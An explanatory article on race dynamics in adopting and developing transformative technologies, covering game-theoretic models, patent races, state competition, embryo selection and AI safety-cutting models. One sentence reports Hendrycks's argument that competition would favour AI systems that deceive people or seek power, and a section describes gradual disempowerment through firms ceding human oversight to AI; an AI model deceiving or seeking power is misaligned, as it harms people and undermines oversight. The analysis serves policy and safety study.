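# Race dynamics and the pressure to adopt transformative technologies

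## What an adoption race is, and the games used to describe it

Race dynamics are the pressures that arise when a technology's value to its owner depends on who else has it and who had it first. Economists study these pressures among firms, and political scientists study them among states. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from both fields.

Financial trading offers a small example. In 2010 the company Spread Networks finished a new fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. Older cables followed railway lines and went around mountains, but this one ran nearly straight and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. The difference mattered a great deal to high-frequency traders, whose computers profit by reacting first when a price moves in one city before the matching price moves in the other. Once some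 traders could use the cable, the rest had to pay for it too or lose those contests. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, report that microwave links soon made the cable obsolete, with round trips of 8.5 milliseconds. They also found that between 2005 and 2011 the median life of a profit opportunity between two securities that track the same share index fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the profit on each opportunity stayed about the same. Competing had become more expensive, but the profits that traders were competing for had not disappeared. The races have continued since. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, counted about one a minute for each stock in London's FTSE 100 index, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

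A transformative technology, unlike a trading cable, is one whose wide use would change economic or military power on the scale of industrialisation. A development race is a contest to be the first to build a technology. An adoption race is a contest in which each actor takes up an existing technology partly because rivals have done so or may do so. Spread Networks was in a development race with anyone who might build a faster link, and its customers were in an adoption race with one another. A development race usually has few competitors and ends when one of them builds the technology, whereas an adoption race draws in anyone who competes with a buyer and has no such endpoint, since everyone can eventually buy the technology. Much of the pressure in an adoption race comes from the position of the hold-out, an actor that declines to adopt after rivals have adopted.

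An actor may adopt a technology early because it is useful, or to gain a first-mover advantage, which is the benefit of being earlier than its rivals, beyond the value of the technology itself. First-mover advantage was nearly the whole reason to adopt the cable early. A steam engine would have been worth having even if no competitor owned one, so quick adoption on its own is weak evidence of a race.

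### Three games with different remedies

Game theory reduces such situations to choices and payoffs. Suppose two actors, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. Racing can mean building faster or adopting sooner. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable in that sense, but it can still be bad for everyone.

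In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher numbers are better. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

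If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each. Both would prefer to hold back and get 3 each, but either could then get 4 by racing alone. Budish and colleagues describe the trading race in these terms. In their model, all the traders would be better off if they could commit not to invest in speed, but each has a reason to invest.

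A promise does not help here, because each side gains by breaking it. Someone has to enforce restraint by changing the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 for racing would cut the payoff from racing alone to 2.5 and from racing together to 0.5, making holding back the better choice in both columns. Budish and colleagues propose a subtler change for exchanges, which would collect orders and settle them in a batch once a second. A lead of one millisecond would then be worth a thousandth of what it is worth in a continuous market. An exchange can impose that rule on everyone who trades there, but states have no authority above them to do the same. Oye (1985) starts from this problem in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, but adds that repeated play can partly replace an enforcer, since each side must weigh the gain from racing today against losing the other side's restraint tomorrow.

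The stag hunt takes its name from a parable of Rousseau's. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. In an adoption race of this kind, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
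| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (4 against 3), and if B races, A does better by racing (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses the game to test language models, lists a third equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. This equilibrium marks the point at which A's best choice changes. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so A should hold back if *p* is higher than that and race if it is lower.

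The remedy in a stag hunt is assurance, through inspections, open records, or other measures that give each side good reason to expect restraint from the other. How much assurance A needs depends on how badly a lone hold-out fares. If that payoff falls from 1 to −5, A must be seven-eighths sure that B will hold back, up from one half. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, treats this vulnerability as the main driver of conflict between states that would all be content with peace. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. He points to the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

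In deadlock both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is again the better choice in both columns (4 against 2, then 3 against 1), and the only equilibrium is mutual racing, but this time both sides prefer it to mutual restraint. Enforcement and inspections therefore don't help, and nothing changes until the parties want something different. New information can sometimes change what they want. According to Oye, American negotiators in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks tried to change how their Soviet counterparts understood their own interests by teaching them the logic of mutual assured destruction.

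A laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how danger can also change the game players face, even if their preferences stay the same. In each round, a player who develops unsafely while the other is safe earns 2.4, two unsafe players earn 2 each, two safe players earn 1 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 0.6. Judged by these payoffs alone, each round is a deadlock. But unsafe rounds also build up a risk that the player loses its winnings. If that risk can rise above about 13 per cent, two players who always develop safely do better on average than two who never do, even though developing unsafely still pays more in every round.

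From outside, all three games can look alike, with both sides racing and complaining about it. Oye advises suspecting deadlock first whenever there is conflict, before asking why two parties failed to reach a bargain, because perhaps neither wanted one. Decision-makers can also misread which game they are in. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered three cases. If Britain built alone, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. He favoured building and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the case in which neither built.

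Which game Britain faced depends on how it ranked the missing case, in which neither side builds. By Nicholson's account, Britain would have been better off in this case than if both sides built, because its position would be the same and it would keep the money, so the game was not a deadlock for Britain. If the defensive advantage of building alone was worth the price, Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it preferred that neither side build, as in a stag hunt, and talks with Russia might have spared it the cost of a railway.

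### When a rival's adoption adds to the pressure

People often say that a rival's move forced them to adopt a technology. Taken strictly, this means that one actor's adoption raises another's incentive to adopt, which is called strategic complementarity. The incentive is the difference between what an actor gets by adopting and what it gets by not adopting. A rival's adoption may make an actor worse off without changing that difference, in which case it adds no pressure to adopt.

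In the stag hunt table, A's gain from racing is −1 when B holds back and +1 when B races, so A is better off racing only if B does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the gain is 1 in both columns, so A would race even if it were certain that B never would. If a lone hold-out got 0 instead of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but A's gain from racing would be 1 when B holds back and 2 when B races. A stag hunt therefore always involves complementarity, but a prisoner's dilemma does not necessarily, and anyone who attributes an adoption to a competitor needs to show that the competitor's adoption increased the gain from adopting.

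A rival's adoption can also weaken a firm's incentive to adopt, in which case the two firms' choices are strategic substitutes rather than strategic complements. Both terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly*, an article on firms that compete in more than one market. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's 2006 survey of research on competition and innovation, gives a clear example of substitutes. Two firms can each pay to develop a cheaper way of making the same product, but if both had it, price competition would push the price down to cost. After one firm succeeds, the other would not recover its spending, so it stays out. The corresponding game is chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. In the equilibria where neither driver randomizes, one keeps going and the other swerves, so a rival's commitment to race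 is a reason to stop.

A leading firm's research can make a follower's research more or less effective, depending on how well the leader can keep its knowledge to itself. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), under strong patents the leader's extra research gives it more exclusive control and makes the follower's research less effective. Where knowledge leaks through imitation, reverse engineering or staff who change jobs, the leader's extra research makes the follower's more effective. Such leaks favour fast following, which means staying close behind a leader at lower cost by using what the leader has already shown or released.

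Complementarity also applies to safety measures. In a race to the bottom, actors successively cut precautions to avoid losing ground to rivals. This requires the assumption, beyond rivalry itself, that one side's cut strengthens the other side's reason to cut.

### Patent races and rival states

Economic work on this subject began with patents. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each make a single investment, *x*, which gives them a constant rate of discovery, *h*(*x*). A firm succeeds by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−*h*(*x*)*t*). The first to succeed takes the whole prize, and a firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. Adding a rival makes each firm spend less, because it is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes sooner on average. For example, if a lone firm works at a rate of 0.2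 a year, the expected wait is five years. If adding a competitor leads each firm to work at 0.15, the expected wait for the first discovery drops to 1/0.3 years, or about three years and four months. Each firm also spends more than would be best for the firms jointly, because it ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances.

In Loury's equilibrium, research spending is a strategic substitute, meaning that a firm spends less when its rivals spend more. Even so, the technology can arrive faster than anyone would have planned. This result does not depend on his particular formula. *Distributional Competition* (2026) lets each firm choose any pattern of possible breakthrough dates, at a cost, and competition still brings the breakthrough earlier than a planner acting for all the firms would choose. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when some firms can observe what others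 have already invested, total spending rises with the amount of information.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), objects that models like Loury's do not describe a race, because a firm's past work has no effect on its present chances and so no firm can ever be ahead. In the paper's own model, experience improves a firm's chances. In the simplest case, one firm alone could make a profit, but two firms that both stayed in to the end would each expect a loss. The firm with the head start will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. The follower can foresee this and drops out at once, however small the head start. Competition revives if the follower can leapfrog, either because research has several stages and it might finish one first, or because the leader sees the follower's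 progress only after a delay. In later simulations that Gilbert reviews, followers even outspend leaders, who rely on the knowledge they have already built up.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, moved the question from invention to adoption. In their model, two firms choose when to adopt an existing technology. Waiting makes it cheaper or better, but each firm wants to adopt just before the other, which pushes the first adoption earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. If the gain from adopting first is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both adopt late and together, which is the best outcome they can share. The result of equal profits for first and second adopters holds for two firms but does not generally extend to larger groups.

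Scholars of international politics arrived at similar models by studying the fear of attack. In 1959 Kenneth Waltz used Rousseau's hunters to illustrate why states without a common government fail to secure what they all want. He later argued that competition makes states imitate one another. Thomas Schelling was more hopeful, arguing in 1960 that rivals can restrain each other when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome. Jervis asked which conditions make states more likely to cooperate, and focused on the security dilemma: many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened every country with a coast or colonies. Patent races have no counterpart to this, because a firm that loses one misses out on a prize but survives. Harrison Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games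 and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states.

Recent work on AI combines the two traditions by adding a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms compete for profit as in a patent race, but they share the hazard that the leading technology creates. When that hazard is high relative to profits, the firms are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces the view, held by some writers, that states racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) are also in a stag hunt.

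### Who is competing in AI in late 2026

The development race is most visible among a few American companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of capability development so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, soon supported the idea. An open letter with over 1,300 signatures from computer scientists asked Washington to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. Critics of the September proposals warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The call for pacing prompted Fudenberg and Koh (2026) to model two profit-seeking firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The obstacle they identify is that each company may reason that if it slows down, a rival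 will press ahead. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The adoption race is wider than the development race because it includes any business, army or public agency whose competitors might use these systems first.

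## The case that competition leaves no choice but to adopt

On one view of adoption races, the people who run firms, armies and governments have little say in whether a transformative technology spreads. They differ in caution, so a few of them will adopt anything that brings an advantage. The rest then lose customers, security or influence until they adopt too or are replaced by someone who will. This can happen even if nobody likes the technology, as long as adopters gain at the expense of hold-outs and hold-outs cannot bear the loss for long. How long they can bear it depends on what they are competing for.

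### Ten firms and a machine

Price competition is the simplest case. Ten firms each sell 100 units a year at a price of 10. A unit costs 8 to make, so each firm earns 200. A new machine cuts the unit cost to 6 and costs 150 a year. The first firm to install it still sells at 10, so it earns 4 on each unit and 250 in total after paying for the machine. The others install it too, and as they compete for customers the price falls to 8. A firm with the machine now earns 2 on each unit, which leaves 50 after paying for the machine. A firm without it sells at cost and earns nothing.

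| One firm's yearly profit | Price still at 10 | Price down to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **With the machine** | 250 | 50 |
| **Without the machine** | 200 | 0 |

Adopting earns a firm 50 more in both columns, yet all ten firms would rather have kept their old equipment and their 200 a year, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The gain from adopting is 50 whether or not rivals have the machine, so there is no strategic complementarity here, though managers might well say that rivals forced them to adopt. There would be strategic complementarity if hold-outs also lost customers. If the price settled at 9 and a hold-out could sell only 50 units, it would earn 50 while an adopter earned 150, so the gain from adopting would double to 100.

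Together the firms lose 1,500 a year, but buyers pay 2 less on each of 1,000 units and gain 2,000, so society is 500 better off. Forced adoption can therefore be good for society even when every adopter regrets it. In this example the firms' incentive matches society's, because each machine raises its owner's profit by 50 and saves 50 more in production costs than it costs to run.

Suppose the machines also pollute a river and harm people who neither make nor buy the goods. If each machine does 40 of damage a year, the total is 400 and society is still 100 ahead, but if each does 60, the total is 600 and society is 100 worse off. Society breaks even at 50 per machine, but the damage doesn't affect the firms' payoffs, so they adopt regardless. Under a tax equal to the damage, adopting would still pay 10 more than holding out if the damage were 40 a machine. If it were 60, adopting would pay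 10 less, so all ten firms would keep their old equipment.

Replacing workers with AI can also hurt the firms that do it, because the workers then have less to spend on what the firms sell. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), a firm keeps the whole saving from each task it automates but bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales, where *N* is the number of firms in the market. Let *s* be the saving per task, *ℓ* the spending lost per task, and *k* the rate at which further tasks get harder to automate. As long as some tasks stay with people, each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the share that would maximise the firms' joint profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

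In the paper's illustration, AI does a task for 30 per cent of the wage, so *s* is 70 per cent of the wage, and *ℓ* is 35 per cent. Ten firms would then automate 1.9 times as much as is best for them jointly. A monopolist would automate the right amount, because it would bear all the lost sales. As with the machine, a firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, so each would automate too much even if it foresaw the result perfectly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that of the policies they examine, including a universal basic income and a tax on capital income, only a tax on automation would eliminate the excess automation. However, their measure of welfare adds up owners' profits and workers' incomes and leaves out any gain to buyers from lower prices, which was the entire social benefit in the ten-firm case.

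A hold-out that earns nothing could carry on for years if its owner didn't mind, but the same factory would earn 50 a year for anyone willing to install the machine. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that income is worth 1,000, so a buyer can offer a good price for the business. If the owner sells, the firm may keep its name and most of its staff, losing only the person who declined the machine. Competition of this kind replaces decision-makers as well as companies, and an owner who refuses on principle has to keep turning down offers.

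### Armies, networks and rank

States compete over security as well as income, and a state that falls behind may have to give up territory or submit to threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, argues that states compete in AI for their security, even if they have no wish to dominate anyone, because AI could transform both economic and military power. Leaders have often reasoned this way about industry. In 1931, Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under" (quoted in Milner and Solstad, *Technological Change and the International System*).

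Buyers gained 2,000 from the machines, but military adoption usually has no comparable group that benefits. If two states acquire weapons that offset each other, both have spent the money and neither is safer. Nicholson expected the same result from rival railways to Seistan. Technologies with civilian uses are different, since a railway built out of fear of a neighbour also carries grain.

Communication technologies become more useful to each user as more people use them, and these network effects put pressure on holdouts. A supplier that insists on paper orders will lose business once its customers all order through one electronic system, however well paper worked before. Standards add to the pressure, because when most of an industry settles on one format, a company that keeps another has trouble finding parts and trained staff, even if its format was better. Here a rival's adoption does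 raise the incentive to adopt, but the incentive is weak at the start, because the first owner of a telephone had nobody to call. Network effects can therefore keep everyone on an old technology for a long time, and they force adoption only after enough others have switched.

Competition for rank has no such slow start. If a university admits the 100 applicants with the highest scores, a family that hires a tutor takes a place from another family. If every family hires one and all the scores rise equally, the same 100 get in and everyone has paid for tutoring. But a family that stopped would drop down the list. Unless the lessons are worth having for their own sake, the money is wasted, much as it was on the offsetting weapons.

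### Selection and imitation among states

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of how such pressures affect states in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. He borrowed the idea from economics, where unprofitable firms go bankrupt, so the firms that remain are profitable, whatever their owners' aims. States that neglect their security likewise risk decline or destruction. The survivors copy the weapons and methods of the most successful state before it can defeat them, and the forces of the major powers come to look alike.

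In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory of technology based on similar ideas, which he called military-economic adaptationism. According to this theory, economic and military competition confines societies and their technologies to certain paths, because societies that stray from them lose wealth or power. Dafoe offered it as a mechanism for technological determinism, roughly the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society. Most scholars use that label only to dismiss a claim, and many prefer constructivist accounts, in which people and institutions decide what a technology becomes.

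Dafoe argued that each view can be right within limits, most prominently the scale of the analysis. Engineers, managers and unions may well decide how machines are used in a single factory, but across many states and long periods, competition may filter out most choices that put a state at too great a disadvantage. Because the theory depends on competition, it implies little about places or periods where rivalry is mild. It also cannot establish whether a hospital must buy a particular system this year, because a pattern that holds across centuries is compatible with many individual refusals.

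### Slow selection and opposition at home

Selection between states may be too weak to support the argument. Waltz himself remarked that few states die, whereas many firms do. Selection is also slow. Suppose a technology makes its adopters' economies grow one percentage point a year faster than those of hold-outs. If the adopters start with 10 per cent of world output, they need about 440 years to reach 90 per cent. With a gap of ten points, they would still need about 44. Selection had not eliminated imprudent states by the 1930s, when Germany and Japan began to gamble on conquering their regions.

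The argument therefore has to rest mostly on imitation. Imitation can be fast, but it depends on the judgement of leaders, who may overrate a threat, copy the wrong thing, or decide that they can accept being behind. Leaders who are behind have more to lose by declining to adopt, but they still have a choice.

Leaders who want to adopt a new technology also face opposition at home. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and established industries and their workers often press governments to keep it out. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that the effect of lobbies is equivalent to half the observed variation in how technologies spread. On that evidence, domestic politics regularly outweighs the pressure to keep up.

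Milner and Solstad answer that foreign competition limits what these lobbies can achieve. In their model, a government decides how much to support a new technology. Firms offer it money or votes to hold back, and consumers offer the same to go ahead. The government may later have a dispute with another state. If one side is much stronger, the weaker side backs down and suffers a loss, and if they are closely matched, both escalate. Adoption makes a state stronger, which helps most when disputes are likely and when states are close in strength, because a small improvement then changes the outcome against more possible opponents. Foreign danger also weakens resistance at home, since firms that dislike the technology would suffer from a defeat too. Competition therefore moves the government away from blocking the technology and towards promoting it, but never to full support as long as both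 groups contribute.

To test this, Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They compared periods when a few states held most of the world's power with periods when it was more widely spread. Use of a technology per head grew by 4.26 per cent in an average year. When the concentration of power was one standard deviation below its mean, they estimated growth at 5.6 per cent, or about 31 per cent faster. This effect was larger than those they found for war or a change of political regime.

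Competition explains worldwide waves of adoption better than single decisions. The concentration of power among states alone explains between about 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in the global pace of adoption. When the unit is one technology in one country in one year, the whole regression explains about 9 per cent, so other factors mostly decide a particular adoption. Fear of rivals may also not be the only cause. Milner and Solstad point out that when power is spread out, more states are willing to sell technology and it is harder for them to withhold it jointly, so adoption could speed up because buying gets easier. The measure of power also includes steel output and energy use, which rise as technology spreads, so adoption could be affecting measured power as well. Their results hold with a measure based only on military strength and population, which makes this reverse effect less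 likely.

### Embryo selection for intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to embryo selection, which is slower than any of these technologies and at least as contested. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors usually create several embryos and transfer one. Genetic tests could let parents choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. In a 2014 article, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom concluded that this would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make the effects far larger, because a laboratory could then breed several generations of embryos without waiting for children to grow up.

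In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom argued that national bans would not last. Once some countries had adopted the practice and the results began to show, the others would risk falling behind in science, wealth, military power and prestige. Parents would see selected children taking the places at elite schools and would want the same for their own. He thought attitudes might change within as little as a decade after the technology was shown to work. His argument combines states' military vulnerability with families' competition for rank, and it depends on the benefits being large and visible.

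In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen used genetic research from 2016 and 2017 to estimate the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos. Common genetic variants could then explain at least a third of the differences in intelligence scores, which put an upper limit of about 9 IQ points on the gain. This limit can be reconstructed from the variation between siblings, which is only about half of the total genetic variation. The embryos' predicted scores would therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.33/2), or about 6 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or a little over 9 points.

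Companies have since begun selling the service. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American firm, Heliospect Genomics, was offering couples predictions of their embryos' intelligence and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. Families had begun to compete, at least among the rich. Nations had not begun to compete by the end of 2025, when no government had made selecting embryos for intelligence a national policy. No child had yet been born from human eggs or sperm grown from stem cells.

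If one birth in a hundred involved selection and each of those children gained the full 9 points, the average for the whole generation would rise by 0.09 points, and the children would not start work for about twenty years. No rival government would notice so small a difference in its trade or defences. Bostrom's prediction concerns what nations do after a rival has shown large gains, so it is still untested.

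### When the technology takes over decisions

AI systems can spread much faster than that, since a company can copy software in minutes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from machines that do people's work to systems that make their decisions. They expect AI eventually to make better and faster choices about investment, supplies and the use of resources. A firm that kept strict human oversight would then lose ground to firms that gave up control, and investors would move their money to businesses that can grow by adding computers. Automation would also speed up because people expect it. If people and employers think a skill will soon be worthless, they stop paying to teach it, which leaves fewer capable people when the next round of automation arrives.

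In 2023, Hendrycks made a related argument about the AI systems themselves. He expected companies and armies under competitive pressure to keep and copy whichever systems served them best, including ones that deceive people or seek power.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that economies and governments serve people largely because they need them. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to give its citizens a say. People could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if machines never suddenly seized power, and even while growth made people richer. In the ten-firm example, a government outside the market could tax the polluting machines. Here, part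 of the harm is that the government's ties to the people it is supposed to protect would weaken.

The argument also applies to domestic opposition, which has slowed many earlier technologies. Workers have leverage because they can strike or withhold their skills, and they lose it as AI replaces them. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from AI can spend more on influencing law and public opinion. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance would be strongest early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

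Their case rests more on reasoning about incentives than on observed events, and the events so far are ambiguous. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But a firm with no competitors would also save money by removing roles it did not need, so Dorsey's explanation is not evidence of pressure from rivals. Cutting jobs also does not show that a company has handed its important decisions to software.

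Competition can eliminate human oversight only where the oversight costs a firm more than the mistakes it prevents. A bank that pays for its own bad loans has a reason to keep people checking loan decisions, even if its competitors decide faster. A company whose mistakes mainly hurt strangers has much less reason to keep human checks, unless the law makes it pay for the harm.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Developing AI requires chip factories, electricity, investors and a working legal system. If the spread of AI damaged the economy and the state badly enough, progress could stall before people had lost most of their influence. Each firm would have had the same reason to adopt AI up to that point, but the result might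 be a general breakdown instead of a smoothly running economy that no longer needs people.

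## The case that racing makes developers trade safety for speed

Competition may also affect how carefully developers build a technology. Precautions take time, money and skilled people, so a developer that skips them may finish sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is faster and easier to build if its makers disregard safety. It adds that a race would leave less time for safety research, draw resources away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Most formal models deal with the first problem, where developers knowingly take fewer precautions to get ahead.

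### A model of teams that skimp on safety

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that a journal published in 2016. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to *µ* equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

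A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 1.5, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by 1.5 times what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

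Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams are then all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning gives it an expected payoff of *s*, and losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning is worth *es* more and the cut brings a gain of *εes*/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

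*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, they choose complete safety.

If two bitter rivals (*e* = 1, *µ* = 1.5) both start from complete safety, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.0067 and loses 0.005, so it cuts. At *s* = 0.75 the gain has also fallen to 0.005, and the cutting stops with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. With five teams, a cut of 0.01 adds just as much to a team's chance of winning as before, but the loss drops to 0.002 because a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, and each team wins only one race in five. Safety falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

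Safety cuts also reinforce one another, which is necessary for a race to the bottom. When a rival drops precautions, a team becomes less likely to win. Dropping its own precautions then adds less expected risk, because those precautions matter only if it wins.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, a team with capability *x* chooses safety *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. The two bitter rivals each choose safety equal to half their capability. The strongest possible team chooses 0.75, the level both chose when they didn't know even their own capability, and any weaker team chooses less. The winner's capability is 1 on average, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

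If all capabilities are public, only the best team's lead over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The best team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. When *e* is 1, the runner-up gets nothing from a rival's success and would give up every precaution to win, so the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. A runner-up with less enmity would rather see a careful leader succeed than win recklessly itself, so the leader can be more careful. With two teams and *e* at 1, the lead averages 0.5, but a lead above 1 adds no further safety, so average safety is a little below 0.5 and the risk is about 52 per cent.

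| Risk of disaster when *µ* = 1.5 | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column and removes it in the no-information case. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, but extra teams can make a race with private information safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

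Armstrong and colleagues drew most attention to the effect of information, which they called a curse. In the table, most of the harm comes from teams learning their own capability. For two bitter rivals, the risk doubles when each team learns its own capability, then rises by only two percentage points when they learn each other's. When *e* is 0.5, learning each other's capability lowers the risk slightly.

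The percentages are not forecasts, partly because the model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions. If complete neglect led to disaster only one time in ten, teams would have less reason to be careful. The two uninformed rivals would then drop all precautions and run a risk of 10 per cent, rather than the 2.5 per cent found by dividing the original risk by ten.

### Luck, secrecy and disclosure

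The highest score always wins in this model, whereas real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better score always wins and the race is the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

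Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to change the winner. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When capabilities become public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. In a simulation with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information safer than private when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The curse of information therefore holds only in part. States that know nothing are still at least as safe as states that know only their own strength, but telling rivals about each other can lower the risk in a race where luck matters.

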